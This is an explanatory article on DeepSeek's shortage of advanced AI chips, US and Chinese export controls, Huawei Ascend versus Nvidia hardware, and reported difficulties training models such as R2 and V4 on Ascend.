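# DeepSeek's shortage of advanced chips and its reported trouble training on Huawei Ascend

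## Background: DeepSeek, its chips and what training demands of them

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce text. It publishes its models' weights, the numbers a network has learned, so that anyone with enough hardware can run the models. Liang Wenfeng, an engineer from Zhejiang University, founded the company in July 2023 and still runs it. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang and two classmates started in 2016, funded DeepSeek and owns it. High-Flyer used machine learning to trade, and DeepSeek later used the fund's computing clusters for research.

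DeepSeek depends on AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most companies use graphics processors (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia, and the main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend. The US government restricts sales of Nvidia's chips to China, while the Chinese government presses companies to buy domestic ones. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, not money. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had failed to train its next model on Ascend. Judging these statements requires knowing which chips DeepSeek could buy and why a chip that runs a finished model well may still be poor at training one.

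### The models, from V3 to V4

DeepSeek released V3, the model that first brought it wide attention, in December 2024. The company put the cost of the computing at $5.6 million, which is tiny by American standards (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further. R1 matched OpenAI's equivalent, and US technology stocks at one point lost $1 trillion in value in the selloff that followed.

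Observers then expected an R2, but DeepSeek never released a model under that name. In August 2025 it released V3.1 instead, with 685 billion parameters (weights). According to *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025), V3.1 combined quick answers and step-by-step reasoning, which DeepSeek had previously kept in separate models. Combining them removed much of the need for a separate R2, so the absence of a model called R2 is not in itself evidence of a failed training run.

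DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. Its technical report placed V4 about three to six months behind the best American models. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites industry sources who say the company plans to train V5 on Ascend.

V3 and its successors use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of the network holds many sub-networks, called "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This reduces computation because each token uses only a fraction of the parameters. But it adds communication between chips, because the chosen experts often sit on different chips and the data has to travel to them and back.

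### Which Nvidia chips DeepSeek could buy

US rules of October 2022 required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. The link limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but cut its link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies could buy the H800 without a licence for about seven months in 2023.

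In October 2023 the US government closed that route. The new rule dropped the link test and instead limited processing power, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The H800 scores about 15,800, above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of control began for a chip of its density. Fortune (2023) reported that China and the other places under the curbs had provided about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and that the company expected those sales to fall significantly.

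Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until mid-April 2025, when Washington began to require one for it too. Nvidia wrote down $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments, according to The Decoder. Washington began granting licences in July, and in August the Trump administration announced that it would take 15% of the revenue from these sales. By the end of August the government had published no regulation to implement the arrangement, and Fortune (2025) noted that Nvidia had booked no H20 revenue from China in the quarter.

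By then Beijing had also become an obstacle. Goldman recounts that Chinese authorities moved to restrict purchases from Nvidia after US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television in July 2025 that America did not sell China even its "third-best" chips. Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said he was "disappointed" by the growing pressure.

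The same thing happened with the H200, a better chip that is an H100 with larger and faster memory. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing export licences case by case instead of presuming denial (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Beijing then withheld its own approval in order to favour domestic chips such as Huawei's, according to The Daily Upside. In July a US official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal". *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities let in the first deliveries in August under their own import licences, but that most of the chips the US allowed each buyer had to stay outside the mainland.

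Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason. Around 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong that month because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. On 15 November Washington issued a rule on remote access aimed at this practice, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

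"Embargo" was a fair word for DeepSeek's position in 2024, when the rules that mattered were American. It describes late 2026 less well, since Chinese developers are now short of Nvidia chips partly because their own government wants them to use other chips.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

That something else is, above all, Ascend. Huawei's 910B was the standard part when DeepSeek was building V3. The 910C, which reached customers in quantity in 2025, joins two such processors in one package. For 2026 Huawei announced two versions of a new design: the 950PR, with cheaper and slower memory, for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, and the 950DT, with faster memory, for generating answers and for training. (Inference means running a finished model to answer users.)

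The figures below come from Nvidia's data sheets and, for the newer Ascend chips, from the roadmap Huawei presented in September 2025. One TFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations per second. FP8 is a family of 8-bit number formats. A dash means the roadmap gave no figure.

| Chip | Peak at 16 bits (TFLOPS) | Peak at FP8 (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) |
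|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
| Ascend 910B | 280–400, by version | none | up to 64 | 1.6 | 392 |
| Ascend 910C | 800 | none | 128 | 3.2 | 784 |
| Ascend 950PR | – | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 2,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | – | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 2,000 |

The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic throughput but more and faster memory. It is therefore decent for inference, where fetching weights from memory is often the bottleneck, but weak for training. The 910C's specifications look close to the H100's, but it lacks FP8 support, which Huawei added only with the 950 series. DeepSeek said in August 2025 that V3.1's number format, UE8M0, suited domestic chips that were about to appear.

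Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in an interview on the front page of the People's Daily on 10 June 2025 that "our single chips are still one generation behind the US" (translated in Schneider, 2025, *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*). He added that Huawei makes up for this by joining many chips into clusters, and later claimed that the results match the state of the art. Schneider suspects that the first remark is an understatement, since Huawei and Beijing both gain if Washington thinks it can safely ease its controls. Still, the table partly supports the remark, as the 910C of 2025 falls a little short of the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022 and had already followed with a new generation.

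The clusters Ren had in mind are what Huawei calls SuperPODs, or supernodes, which connect many Ascend chips on one fast internal network so that software can treat them almost as a single machine. The first, CloudMatrix 384, links 384 Ascend 910C chips for a combined peak of about 307,000 TFLOPS. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a new data centre. Their combined peak FP8 throughput would match that of about 81,000 H100s, but peak throughput is a poor guide to training performance.

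### Why training is harder than inference

During inference, data passes through the network in one direction and the weights stay fixed. Each token requires roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter. Separate groups of chips can serve different users independently.

In training, the chips first run a batch of text forward through the network and keep the intermediate results, called activations. They compare the model's predictions with the real text, then work backwards to compute a gradient for every parameter, which measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the error. An optimiser uses the gradients to adjust the weights. For a large model, this cycle often repeats more than a hundred thousand times. Training takes more arithmetic than inference, about six operations per active parameter per token, and the increase in memory is larger still. A common method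 uses 16 bytes per parameter to store the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. A model the size of V3.1 therefore needs 11 terabytes, the memory of about 137 H800s, not counting activations. For inference at one byte per parameter, nine H800s can hold the same model.

No single machine can do this, so engineers spread the job over thousands of chips that work in lockstep for weeks. Groups of chips process different batches and must average their gradients before any group can start the next step. Within a group, chips that hold different parts of the model pass activations forward and gradients back, and a mixture-of-experts model also has to send tokens between chips in many of its layers. The slowest chip or link holds up all the others, so the H800's slower links handicapped DeepSeek even though the chip's arithmetic speed was intact.

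Because the chips in a training run work in lockstep, one failure also halts the whole run. If each chip fails on average once in five years, or 43,800 hours, a cluster of 2,000 will have a failure about every 22 hours, and a cluster of 10,000 about every four and a half hours. Each time, engineers must replace the chip and restart from the last saved copy of the model, losing the work done since. When a chip fails in an inference service, the service drops a few requests and sends the rest to other machines.

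Training is also more vulnerable than inference to numerical errors. Chips round every result. A bad rounding in inference affects at most one answer, but in training it enters the weights, and every later step builds on it. Random errors partly cancel, so after 100,000 steps they add up to about 316 times the size of one error. Errors that all go in the same direction add up to 100,000 times the size of one if nothing corrects them. A small fault in how a chip adds long lists of numbers can therefore go unnoticed for days and then ruin a training run. Number formats with fewer bits leave less margin for error.

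Much of the protection against these problems is in software. Nvidia's CUDA platform has been in use for nearly two decades, and most AI code is written for it. Huawei's equivalent is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). Developers who move a model to Ascend need fast, correct versions of each operation, a backward version of each for training, and reliable code for communication between chips. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state paper Global Times, reports that the move was slow and costly for years, even for inference. DeepSeek did not release its own production inference software for Ascend until 1 December 2026.

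Engineers sum up how well a training run copes with these difficulties in one number, model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that turns into useful model computation:

MFU ≈ (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on a million tokens per second would require 240,000 TFLOPS of useful work. If this ran on 1,000 chips with the 910C's peak of 800 TFLOPS each, the model FLOPs utilization (MFU) would be 30%, because the chips' combined peak is 800,000 TFLOPS. Time that chips spend waiting for data lowers MFU. A chip with a modest peak and a high MFU can therefore train a model faster than one with a higher peak.

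### Pre-training and post-training

Training has two stages, which put very different loads on hardware. In pre-training, the model starts from random weights and learns from trillions of tokens of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then adapts the base model to follow instructions, reason or do a particular task, and it usually needs far less data and time. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, so "training R2" could refer to either stage.

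Press coverage of V4 can blur the difference between training and inference. Gordon writes that DeepSeek said it used Ascend processors to train the model. Chow and Chen, in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, write that on the day of the release Huawei's engineers presented the adaptation of Ascend chips for inference. They add that leading Chinese models still depend on American chips for training. Their account is more specific than Gordon's, and a model can run on a chip without having been trained on it.

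Six weeks later, the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 1,000 910C chips, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, not just a small add-on, so the chips had to compute and exchange gradients for the whole network. This was a real test of Ascend's arithmetic, links and software, but a much weaker test of endurance, because a short run on 1,000 chips involves few of the breakdowns and little of the accumulated error that weeks of pre-training on many thousands of chips would bring.

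## What DeepSeek itself has said about its shortage of chips

The Shenzhen government announced that DeepSeek's largest model had been post-trained on Ascend chips. DeepSeek itself says little about its hardware. Its public record consists of one interview with Liang Wenfeng, some figures in technical papers, a notice about the price of V4, and a series of software releases for Ascend in late 2026.

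### The 2024 interview

Liang gave the interview in July 2024 to An Yong (暗涌, or Waves in English), an outlet of the Chinese technology publisher 36Kr, just after DeepSeek's V2 model had set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. When asked whether he planned to raise money, Liang said he had no such plans in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, in the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*; the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. The Chinese text draws the same contrast just as directly, and a second translation, The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025), has "embargo" where ChinaTalk has "bans on shipments".

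The wording is therefore reliable, but Liang was explaining why he did not need investors. He did not say how many chips DeepSeek had or wanted.

Earlier in the conversation he estimated how much more computing power Chinese developers needed than the best foreign ones. He thought the best Chinese work might be behind by a factor of two in model structure and training dynamics, so that the same result took twice the computing power. Data efficiency might add another factor of two, because Chinese developers needed twice the data and hence twice the computing again. Together that makes four. (The Chinese phrase for the total can also mean "four times more", but the two doublings settle the matter.)

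This fourfold gap is in know-how, so a Chinese lab with free access to H100s would still have needed four times as many as its foreign rival. An embargo compounds the handicap, since a lab with half the chips and a quarter of the efficiency has an eighth of the effective computing power. Liang gave no data for his estimate, and he said DeepSeek was working to close the gap. The low cost of V3, five months later, suggests that DeepSeek had made a good deal of progress.

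Other remarks in the interview make the shortage look less severe. Liang said that any DeepSeek researcher with an idea could use the training cluster at any time, without approval or a cap. A lab short of chips for everyday experiments would probably ration them, so the embargo more likely limited how large a model DeepSeek could plan to train. When the interviewer raised the cost of innovation, Liang answered that Chinese companies lacked confidence and the ability to organise talented people, and he did not mention chips.

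### The hardware DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek and High-Flyer have disclosed the following, mostly in technical papers. The A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, has about a third of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Use | Chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer's research cluster, built before the 2022 controls | about 10,000 A100s | – |
| Training V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 2.79 million |
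| Turning V3's base model into R1 | 512 H800s | 147,000 |
| Serving V3 and R1 for one day, February 2025 | 1,814 H800s on average, 2,224 at peak | about 43,500 |
| Serving V4.1 Flash, December 2026 | Ascend 950DTs, number not given | – |

The V3 training run lasted just under two months. DeepSeek calculated its cost as $5.6 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Its technical report on V3 states that this figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. That work can easily use more computing than the final run. To choose a design, a lab trains many smaller models, compares them and discards most, and some larger runs fail.

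DeepSeek also needs chips to serve its users. On that day in February 2025, it used nearly as many H800s for this as it had used to train V3, and more at the busiest hour. Serving at that level for the 57 days of a V3-sized run would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, almost as much as the training itself. So a company can train a model for a few million dollars and still be short of chips. The low cost may even be a result of the shortage, since Liang said in the interview that DeepSeek studied new model structures to get more capability out of limited resources.

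The figures don't prove a shortage either, because a lab might choose a small run even if it had the chips for a bigger one. But they put DeepSeek well below its American rivals. In the month of Liang's interview, Meta released Llama 3.1. It had trained the largest version on up to 16,000 H100s. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s have the combined arithmetic speed of only about 3,200 H100s.

### The V4 notice and what happened to the price

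When DeepSeek released the preview of V4 in April 2026, it told customers in a pricing notice that "constraints in high-end compute" limited how much text V4-Pro, the larger model, could process for all users together. It said V4-Pro's price would fall once Ascend 950 SuperPODs shipped in volume in the second half of the year.

The notice is good evidence of a shortage of chips for inference, because a company gains little by warning its own customers that service will be limited. DeepSeek did not say in the notice whether it also lacked chips for training.

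The notice does not explain the timing of the price changes that followed. In late May, before the SuperPODs were due, DeepSeek permanently cut V4-Pro's price by 75%, to 6 yuan (about $0.90) per million output tokens, which implies a launch price of 24 yuan. It raised the price in August, when the cheaper hardware should have been on its way. According to Beijing Business Today's *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026), from 17 August a million output tokens cost 27 yuan during the Chinese working day (9:00–12:00 and 14:00–18:00) and 13.5 yuan at other times.

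The May cut can't have been the one DeepSeek had promised. Minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors, leaked in late July, offer a more likely explanation. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had first priced one of its models high because it feared too much demand, then cut the price to a quarter, and that staff cheered the cut. He did not name the model, but the size of the cut matches V4-Pro's. DeepSeek had not confirmed the minutes when they circulated. However, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang was so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which suggests the minutes are genuine.

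If the account is right, DeepSeek used the launch price to hold back demand that its machines could not meet. The August prices seem to serve the same purpose more precisely. DeepSeek's discount applies by the hour, every day, and pushes work out of the seven busiest hours, whereas any service with idle machines might charge half as much at night and at weekends. Wang Chao, an analyst interviewed by Beijing Business Today, saw the price rise as a way to protect service quality as companies began to use V4 on a large scale. The newspaper itself thought DeepSeek was moving upmarket with a stronger model. Both explanations could be true, and the price alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek raised it because of a shortage or to move upmarket.

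### Software for Ascend

DeepSeek received Ascend 950 chips in the second half of 2026. According to ChinaTalk's reading of the leaked minutes, Huawei had allotted it 16,000, fewer than the large internet companies received. In peak FP8 speed, they equal about 8,000 H100s.

On 30 September DeepSeek published Ascend versions of much of the low-level software behind its models. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) lists TileLang, DeepGEMM, DeepEP, TileKernels, FlashMLA and DeepSelect. TileLang is a language for writing kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip. DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, DeepEP moves tokens between the chips that hold different experts, and FlashMLA computes attention, which relates each token to the others. DeepSeek uses DeepGEMM and DeepEP for both training and inference on Nvidia chips, so a large training run on Ascend would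 need equivalents. Publishing them removes one obstacle to such a run, but it isn't evidence that one has happened.

DeepSeek then released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models to the public, on 20 October. In April 2025 it had declined to release its inference engine, partly because maintaining it would be too much for "a small research team focused on developing better models". DeepInfer ran on both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the Ascend 950, but support for Ascend clearly lagged. Riley (2026) notes in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* that all the published benchmarks came from Nvidia hardware, and that two features that keep a model's output identical from run to run worked only on that hardware.

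DeepSeek filled much of this gap on 1 December, when it released its production code for Ascend. It said its own operations had shown that the new generation of Chinese chips, with Ascend as the prime example, could deliver inference "at the highest standards", in Chu's translation. The supporting figures come from two hours of real traffic on V4.1 Flash. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives an average request of about 98,000 tokens, a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token of the answer, and about 138 tokens per second after that.

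Caching accounts for part of this speed. The system had already processed most of the input and kept the intermediate results, so the chips did not have to process 98,000 new tokens in a quarter of a second. As of October, DeepSeek had withheld the code that manages this cache, which would make the result harder for outsiders to reproduce.

DeepSeek also said that each Ascend card brought in revenue of 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. In October it had put the figure for a GPU at $38. If the traffic was comparable, an Ascend card earned a little under half as much, which is respectable for a chip that Huawei makes without access to the most advanced foreign factories.

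The announcement was about inference alone, which is the easier test, and DeepSeek published no figures for a training run on Ascend.

### Is money still not the problem?

DeepSeek completed its first round of outside funding in July 2026, two years after Liang said he had no plans to raise money. It raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money, according to a Chinese article translated by the China newsletter Sinocism (2026). Liang himself invested 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and the investment firm IDG Capital invested 3 billion each, and a national fund for the AI industry invested 1 billion.

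DeepSeek has not said publicly what the money is for. According to the leaked minutes, Liang said it was for keeping staff, whose share options were now worth a good deal, and for buying chips. He said he would gladly spend the whole sum on chips within six months, but doubted he could find enough at a reasonable price. By that account, the 2024 remark still holds, since DeepSeek had more money than it could spend on chips. Shan and Patel likewise write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

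DeepSeek's own revenue figure also suggests that getting chips is harder than financing them. Divided among the 160,000 Ascend chips that it reportedly plans to install in Inner Mongolia, 50 billion yuan comes to 312,500 yuan per chip. A card that earned 118 yuan an hour would bring in that much within about 110 days. This is too optimistic, because it assumes every hour is as good as those two and ignores electricity and other running costs. But chips that pay for themselves at anything like this speed are easy to finance.

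Chips used for training and research, by contrast, earn nothing while they run. According to the minutes, Liang reportedly told investors that China was short of computing power both because companies could not buy the chips and because they invested much less than American companies. Even the full 50 billion yuan, he said, would not be enough to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. These comments are hard to reconcile with the famous remark.

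The claim was more accurate in 2024 than in 2026. In 2024 a hedge fund could pay for training runs that cost a few million dollars, so the embargo limited DeepSeek more than money did. By 2026 the supply of chips still determined how fast DeepSeek could grow, but the company would also have run short of money if it had tried to match the largest American models.

### DeepSeek's reasons to stress the embargo

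Liang's explanation is convenient for his company, because he blames American rules rather than DeepSeek's researchers for its lag behind the best American models. His admission of a fourfold gap in efficiency is more credible, because it reflects badly on Chinese developers.

DeepSeek also had much more reason to publish successes on Ascend than failures, because praising the chips suits Beijing's policy and DeepSeek depends on Huawei for its allotment of them. Shan and Patel describe the relationship as a trade in which Huawei supplies hardware and DeepSeek supplies the models and engineering that make it useful. Chu reports that several Chinese shares linked to Huawei's computing business rose by the daily limit the day after the December announcement. DeepSeek had endorsed domestic chips even before they were on sale, in its comment on V3.1's number format. These incentives don't make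 the inference figures false, and anyone with the right Ascend machines can now run the code.

The releases also reflect a real priority for DeepSeek, which is supporting Chinese chips. Liang complained in 2024 that many of these chips struggled because they had no technical community around them and their makers got information second-hand. Free kernels and a working inference system directly address that complaint. According to ChinaTalk, he told investors in 2026 that he bought from Huawei mainly to support a domestic hardware ecosystem and added, in a much-disputed remark, that DeepSeek could also "acquire some noncompliant chips".

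DeepSeek's software shows that the company has not disclosed all the hardware it has used. Among Nvidia chips, the October version of DeepInfer supports Blackwell but not the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800, H20 and H200. DeepSeek must have had access to Blackwell chips, owned or rented abroad, to tune and benchmark the program, but they are not among the chips it says it trained on. The 10,000 A100s and 2,048 H800s it has disclosed are therefore a minimum, and outsiders cannot work out the size of the shortage from them.

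## What unnamed sources and officials have reported

Most of what outsiders know about DeepSeek's undisclosed chips and its attempts to train on Ascend comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. Some reports are based on six sources and others on only one, and several that look independent repeat each other.

### The Financial Times report on R2

DeepSeek's work with Huawei began with a success in inference. STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, citing a book by Fang Xingdong of Zhejiang University, reported that Huawei's leaders decided on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release, to get DeepSeek's models onto Huawei's cloud quickly. It said that over about three days of the Lunar New Year holiday, the two companies installed and tested more than 3,000 Ascend chips to serve V3 and R1.

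DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Ascend, according to the Financial Times (FT) report of 14 August 2025. Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Ascend instead of Nvidia's systems after it released R1. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) quotes the FT as saying that DeepSeek ran into "persistent technical issues". Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but even with their help no training run succeeded. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025) adds that in August the two companies were still working to make R2 run on Ascend even for inference. DeepSeek had planned to launch the model in May.

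The number of people behind these claims differs from one to the next.

| Claim in the FT report | Sources cited |
|---|---|
| Authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend after R1 | three |
| Technical problems on Ascend drove DeepSeek back to Nvidia for training | the same three |
| Huawei's engineers came to help, yet no training run succeeded | at least two |
| These problems were a main reason R2 missed its May launch | one |
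| Slow data labelling also held R2 up | one other |

The failure on Ascend has decent support, but the claim that it caused the delay rests on one person's account. Fudzilla's *DeepSeek’s R2 model delayed* (2025) cites another person for the second cause, data labelling, which means attaching correct answers or grades to examples so that a model can learn from them. Data labelling is unrelated to chips.

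The FT did not report which Ascend chip DeepSeek used, how many it used, at what stage of training or what went wrong. The chips must have been 910Bs, 910Cs or both, because the 950 series did not exist as a product in early 2025. The stage of training matters more than the chip model. Failure on unfamiliar hardware would be unsurprising if DeepSeek was pre-training a new base model on thousands of chips. It would be more surprising if DeepSeek was post-training an existing base model, as it had done to make R1, because post-training is usually less demanding.

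Several outlets gave a cause for DeepSeek's trouble training R2 that the FT had not given. The FT quoted industry insiders who said that Chinese chips in general lag behind Nvidia's in stability, chip-to-chip links and software, and The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* keeps those remarks separate from its account of R2. But Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model* says that DeepSeek itself encountered unstable performance, slow links and the limits of Huawei's CANN software, and also mentions "hardware failures". All of these are plausible because they are known weaknesses of Ascend, but nobody with knowledge of the R2 attempt is on record as naming any of them.

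Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei is known to have confirmed or denied the report. It appeared in the same week that China's internet regulator summoned Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and smaller firms to justify their purchases of Nvidia's H20. Anyone in the Chinese industry who wanted to keep buying Nvidia chips had a reason to tell a reporter that the domestic alternative had failed. The story may still be true, and DeepSeek's later behaviour is consistent with it, because the company has published a great deal about inference on Ascend but no figures for training.

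### Other explanations for the delay

R2 was already late before anyone mentioned Ascend. On 26 June 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that a shortage of Nvidia server chips in China might slow R2's adoption by customers. Chinese companies and government agencies mostly ran R1 on rented H20s, and a better model would have brought more demand than the cloud providers could meet.

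SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek's newest model delayed by GPU export restrictions* (2025) presents the same report as being about training, with DeepSeek unable to improve R2 because it could not get enough chips. The inference has some logic, because H20s that are serving customers cannot be used for training. But The Information's opening paragraph is about how widely Chinese firms would use R2, and slow adoption would not by itself delay a launch.

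Two sources told The Information that Liang was not yet satisfied with R2. The FT repeated the point in August, and TechRadar's *Chaos at DeepSeek as R2 launch crashes into hardware problems* reports that he asked for more time so that the model could keep DeepSeek competitive. His dissatisfaction doesn't rule out any of the other explanations, since a model can disappoint because of bad data, too little computing power or an unfinished training run.

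The Chinese site Mydrivers, cited by TrendForce, reported two different causes from industry sources. They said that R2 needed much more training data than R1 but the data available in China was poor, and that a severe shortage of high-end GPUs made training inefficient. Mydrivers also said that R1 had been built on OpenAI's training data, but TrendForce's summary gives no evidence for this.

Two weeks after the FT report, on 29 August, The Information cited three people who said that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its smaller models on Huawei's chips while keeping Nvidia's for the largest. This is consistent with the FT's account, since it is roughly what a company would do after the failure the FT reported. Small models need fewer chips for less time, so breakdowns and slow links do less damage. DeepSeek could also satisfy the authorities this way without risking its main product.

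These accounts are reasonably consistent. DeepSeek probably lost time on Ascend, was short of good alternatives, had trouble with its data and did not like the result. It is impossible to say how many weeks of delay each problem caused.

### Did DeepSeek obtain restricted Nvidia chips?

The Information also reported that DeepSeek had a cluster of about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips: 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Together they would match the 16-bit arithmetic speed of about 24,500 H100s, far more than DeepSeek has disclosed. According to retellings of the report, DeepSeek trained R1 on this cluster. DeepSeek says it used 512 H800s to turn V3's base model into R1. Both numbers could be right if the 50,000 were all the chips available to the company.

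Having most of these chips would not have broken any rule. Nvidia sold Chinese companies the H800 and the H20 while the rules allowed it, although SiliconANGLE wrote that they could never buy the H800 legally. Only the 10,000 H100s were off limits from the start. SiliconANGLE suggests that DeepSeek gained access to some of its restricted chips through High-Flyer and to others through shell companies that used public cloud services.

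A more serious allegation followed on 10 December 2025. Six people told The Information that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand chips of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which the US had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Smugglers reportedly first had servers containing the chips installed in data centres in countries that could buy them. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that companies that develop server equipment inspected the installations before the smugglers took the servers apart and shipped them to China in pieces.

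Nvidia called the scheme far-fetched and said it had seen no substantiation and received no tips. This does less to rule out the scheme than it seems to, because Nvidia would not see evidence of a scheme designed to get past inspections. Nvidia also had an interest in denying it, because the company was lobbying Washington for freer sales to China and proof of large-scale smuggling would have helped its opponents.

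In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official made a similar accusation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American hardware from the model before release. If it did, outsiders could not check the accusation by looking for those traces in the released model.

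The two accounts agree, but they may not be independent, because the official could have relied on The Information's story or its sources. DeepInfer is better evidence, since DeepSeek must have tuned it on Blackwell chips, though it could have rented them abroad without any smuggling. The claim that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells is therefore strong, but only unnamed sources support the claim that it had thousands of them inside China.

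### Which chips trained V4

Reports conflict about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, released in April 2026. Gordon and some of the trade press wrote that it used Ascend, while the US official said it used Blackwell. Huawei claimed only that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. Chow and Chen wrote that leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training.

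Huawei claimed only that Ascend chips were used for part of the smaller model's training, which could mean a short stretch of post-training. Huawei had every reason to claim as much as it could, so if DeepSeek had pre-trained V4-Pro on Ascend, Huawei would surely have said so.

The production schedule supports the same conclusion. Three weeks before the release, The Information reported that mass production of the Ascend 950PR was due to begin that month. Pre-training takes weeks or months and has to finish well before a launch, so the new chips came too late to pre-train V4, and any Ascend training must have used the older 910 series or a few early samples of the 950PR. The Information described V4 as able to run on Huawei's latest chips, which refers to inference. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of the chips to offer the model to their customers, and the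 chips' price had risen 20% in a few weeks.

DeepSeek had also let Chinese chipmakers, but not American ones, test V4 before its release. This helps explain why Ascend systems could run the model from the first day. Some journalists may have taken that as a sign that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Ascend systems.

Later reporting from China makes it unlikely that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascend chips. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training. In November, STAR Market Daily wrote that DeepSeek had so far used Ascend mainly for inference, and that it was still an open question whether a top Chinese model could be pre-trained on domestic chips. The newspaper is sympathetic to Huawei and would not have written that if V4 had been pre-trained on Ascend.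 DeepSeek most likely used Nvidia chips, but whether they were Blackwells and where they were located are as uncertain as the smuggling allegation.

### Inner Mongolia and the plans for V5

Bloomberg reported the plan for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia in September 2026. TechNode says the chips are for inference and that DeepSeek had no current plans to train on them. Outlook Business points out that Huawei designed the 950DT for more demanding work than inference.

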